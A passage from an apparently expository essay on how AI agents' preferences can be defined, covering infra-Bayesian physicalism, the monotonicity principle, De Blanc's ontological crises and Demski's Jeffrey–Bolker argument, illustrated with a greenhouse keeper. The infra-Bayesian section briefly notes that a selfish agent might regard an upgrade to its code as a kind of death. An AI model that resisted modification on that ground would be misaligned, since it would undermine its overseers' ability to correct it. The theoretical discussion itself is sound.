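A preference about someone else can face the same difficulty. If Bob wants Alice to be happy and there are two Alices, he has to choose whether to go by their total happiness, their average happiness or some other rule. The difficulty is less pressing for the room keeper, who can reasonably count two warm greenhouses as twice as good as one.

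### Selfish and worldly preferences

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel draw a distinction that still applies even though every agent-state preference can now be a world-state preference. An agent may want to maximize "my own happiness" or "Alice's happiness". To evaluate a world by the first standard, we need to know which agent has the preference, and their theory identifies that agent by its source code. The second standard is the same for every agent. We can call the first preference *selfish* and the second *worldly*.

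Suppose we tell each keeper at the shared boiler to maximize their own warmth. They follow the same instruction, but their rankings of worlds conflict. If we instead tell both to maximize Alice's warmth, they rank worlds the same way, even if one of them is Alice.

This distinction is part of a larger theory, which Kosoy introduces in plain terms in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The laws of physics describe things like fields and particles, not what a particular camera will show. A Cartesian agent therefore needs a *bridge rule* that translates the physical description into its own observations. Bridge rules are complicated, and they let the agent take strange hypotheses seriously. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, the agent may wonder whether the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels go black. This hypothesis is simple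 when stated in terms of pixels, but highly contrived as a claim about physics.

In the proposed alternative, the agent describes the universe from no particular point of view, then looks for places where its own source code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there, so the source code takes the place of the rule ℓ. This suits a program better than a person, but it has a drawback even for programs. Kosoy says that modifying an agent can count as a special case of destroying it. A selfish agent of this kind might therefore have to regard an upgrade to its code as a kind of death, though not the addition of new memories, which are only new inputs.

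### Which computations does the universe run?

A hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's theory covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. It includes the outputs because an agent often doesn't know what a program will return until someone runs it. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent may hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set.

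The *bridge transform* uses such a hypothesis to work out which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical facts depend on the program's output. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The two distributions for the lamp overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the probability that the universe does *not* run the program is at most 0.2. If the lamp were lit with the same probability either way, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

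This sets only a lower limit on how much computation is running. A closer look at the lamp might reveal tiny features that depend on some other program, so the bridge transform never rules out that a computation is running.

The agent's preferences then depend on the outputs of programs and on which computations the universe runs. A selfish agent cares about its own source code running on the inputs it has received, while an agent that wants diamonds cares about simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. The theory also allows for hidden states, so it could represent the room keeper's preference with a program that calculates the room's temperature. But a sufficiently detailed simulation of the greenhouse would carry out the same calculation, so it seems she would have to value a simulated warm room as much as a real one. She still wouldn't value a taped gauge, because it doesn't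 calculate anything about a warm room.

Kosoy and Appel's *monotonicity principle* requires that a world never gets worse when more computations turn out to be running in it, because a closer look can only add to the list of running computations. Their selfish agent follows this principle by judging a world by how well the agent's best-off copy does there. A copy whose life ends early is valued as if its life had continued in the worst way it could have.

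The other two rules for copies, taking the average and taking the total, can violate the principle. Adding a copy with a value of 0.2 to a world that already has one copy with a value of 1 lowers the average. The total rule satisfies the principle as long as every life has a value of at least 0, but adding a copy with a value of −0.5 lowers the total.

Negative values like that are what make the principle hard to accept. For a selfish agent, death must be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy can never make things worse, however much it suffers. For an agent with a worldly preference, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters. Yet people can imagine worlds so full of suffering that it would be better if they didn't exist. Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs" and give four possible explanations, starting with the one they find most plausible:

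1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists.
2. The formalism is wrong. The easiest repair, however, stops it from working properly when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world.
3. Nobody can be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death over a terrible life may reflect a belief in some chance of an afterlife.
4. We should accept the principle and its odd consequences.

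The third explanation seems weak, because someone can prefer death to a life of endless pain without expecting anything after death, and may say so. The first explains why people break the principle but not why they should obey it. The second therefore seems more likely than its place on the list suggests, although we can look for a better repair without first abandoning the rest of the theory.

### When the agent replaces its model

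A preference over world states can become undefined when the agent finds a better model of the world, because a world state is a full description of the world *within a model*. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, leaving its utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's list of what exists.

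A preference over observations avoids the crisis, because the agent has the same sensors whichever model it uses. AIXI's preference for reward is an example. De Blanc still finds this approach unsatisfactory, since a designer cares about changes in the world and reward is only a proxy for them. Hibbard's agents, which calculate utility from a learned model, would need a way to carry their preferences over to each new model they learned.

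De Blanc's method is to translate new states into old ones. Let φ(w | w′) be the probability that the new state *w′* corresponds to the old state *w*. The new utility function is then

u′(w′) = Σ φ(w | w′) u(w), summed over all old states.

To find φ, he also looks for a map from old states to new ones. He chooses the two maps so that each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same answer as the first model gives directly. The models should also predict similar observations. He measures the mismatch with the same formula that active inference uses for risk.

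In De Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A computer search for the best maps produced the matches in the second column below. The third column shows the translated values for this agent, and the last shows the values his map gives for an agent that values the four old positions at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

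| New position | Matching old position | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each old step right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The first agent still wants to stand at the right end, as it should. The second agent's values are less natural. It now values a step near either end at 1 and a step in the middle at 0.5, although it never cared more about the ends before. Equal steps of 0.75 seem like a better translation.

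De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it would take too long to run on large ones. The search found several maps that no small change would improve, and he reports the best of ten runs.

A deeper problem arises if the keeper wants a warm room and discovers that she is in the greenhouse's twin, where the "heater" switch runs a cooler and the gauge's labels are swapped. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' names. The old warm room and the twin's cold room have the same structure because the switch makes both more likely and the gauge usually shows "warm" in both. The method therefore matches them and gives the keeper a preference for a cold room. She keeps using the switch as before and freezes her plants. A model that included the plants might prevent this, if she could see how they were doing.

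The method also has trouble with distinctions the agent has never made. Suppose the keeper has never heard of blight and values a warm room at 0.85. When her new model divides warm rooms into healthy and blighted ones, both match the old "warm room", so the method assigns both a value of 0.85. But most gardeners who learned about blight would want to avoid it.

Kosoy and Appel object to maps from physical states to an ontology of values for a different reason. Such a map is also a bridge rule, so it leads to hypotheses like "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of physics doubles". They attach values to computations partly to avoid needing such a map.

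### Preferences over propositions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that we don't need to start with states of the world. He opposes a view he calls *reductive utility*, which assumes that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that utility is a function of worlds, and that a computer could calculate that function. To show that a rational agent can do without all three assumptions, he uses the *Jeffrey–Bolker* theory, a mathematical version of the framework in which Jeffrey ranked propositions instead of acts. His own position relies more on *logical induction*, a theory that lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that bets can't easily exploit.

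In this theory, an agent assigns each proposition a probability P and a *desirability* V. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

The theory doesn't require complete worlds. If there were complete worlds with utilities, the desirability of a proposition would be the average utility of the worlds in which it is true. But perhaps we can always add more detail to a proposition and never reach a complete world. The agent needs to evaluate only the propositions it can think about, which can be about tables and chairs as well as quarks.

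This gives the keeper more freedom when she learns about blight. Before she learned about it, "the room is warm" had a desirability of 0.85. She can now divide it into "warm and healthy", with desirability 1, and "warm and blighted", with desirability 0.4. If she thinks that a quarter of warm rooms are blighted, the average is still 0.85.

Here, "the room is warm" and "the gauge shows 'warm'" are both propositions, so neither world states nor agent states are basic. We can still distinguish the room keeper from the gauge keeper by their preferences over combinations of these propositions. The room keeper prefers "warm room, 'cold' reading" to "cold room, 'warm' reading", and the gauge keeper has the opposite preference. Their desirabilities for a "warm" reading alone aren't enough to distinguish them. If the heater is on in a room that started cold, the room keeper gives that reading a desirability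 of 0.93, because it usually means that the room is warm.

Demski's argument about computability uses a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate this utility for every complete course of events, because no finite number of days without a press shows that the agent will never press the button. But the agent can keep track of the probability that it will ever press it. Suppose the probability of pressing the button is initially 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. The agent's expected utility is 0 at first, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

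In a review posted below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy replies that the probability may be impossible to compute as well. Suppose someone picks a random computer program at the start, and the button goes down on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any given outcome over a finite number of days, but the probability that the button *ever* goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts, which no program can calculate. She also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate.

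Demski later explained that he had combined three points that could stand separately: we can define beliefs on events without worlds, we can define utility the same way, and uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. Kosoy's example counts mainly against the third point.

She objects that the theory isn't necessary for ontological crises, because infra-Bayesian physicalism deals with them and keeps utility functions. This objection is fair only to the extent that one can accept the monotonicity principle, which she acknowledges is a drawback. She also objects that the theory isn't sufficient, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns. The blight example supports this second objection. The averaging rule allows the keeper to value healthy warm rooms at 1 and blighted ones at 0.4, but it equally allows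 0.8 for healthy rooms and 1 for blighted ones, which would make the keeper prefer blight.
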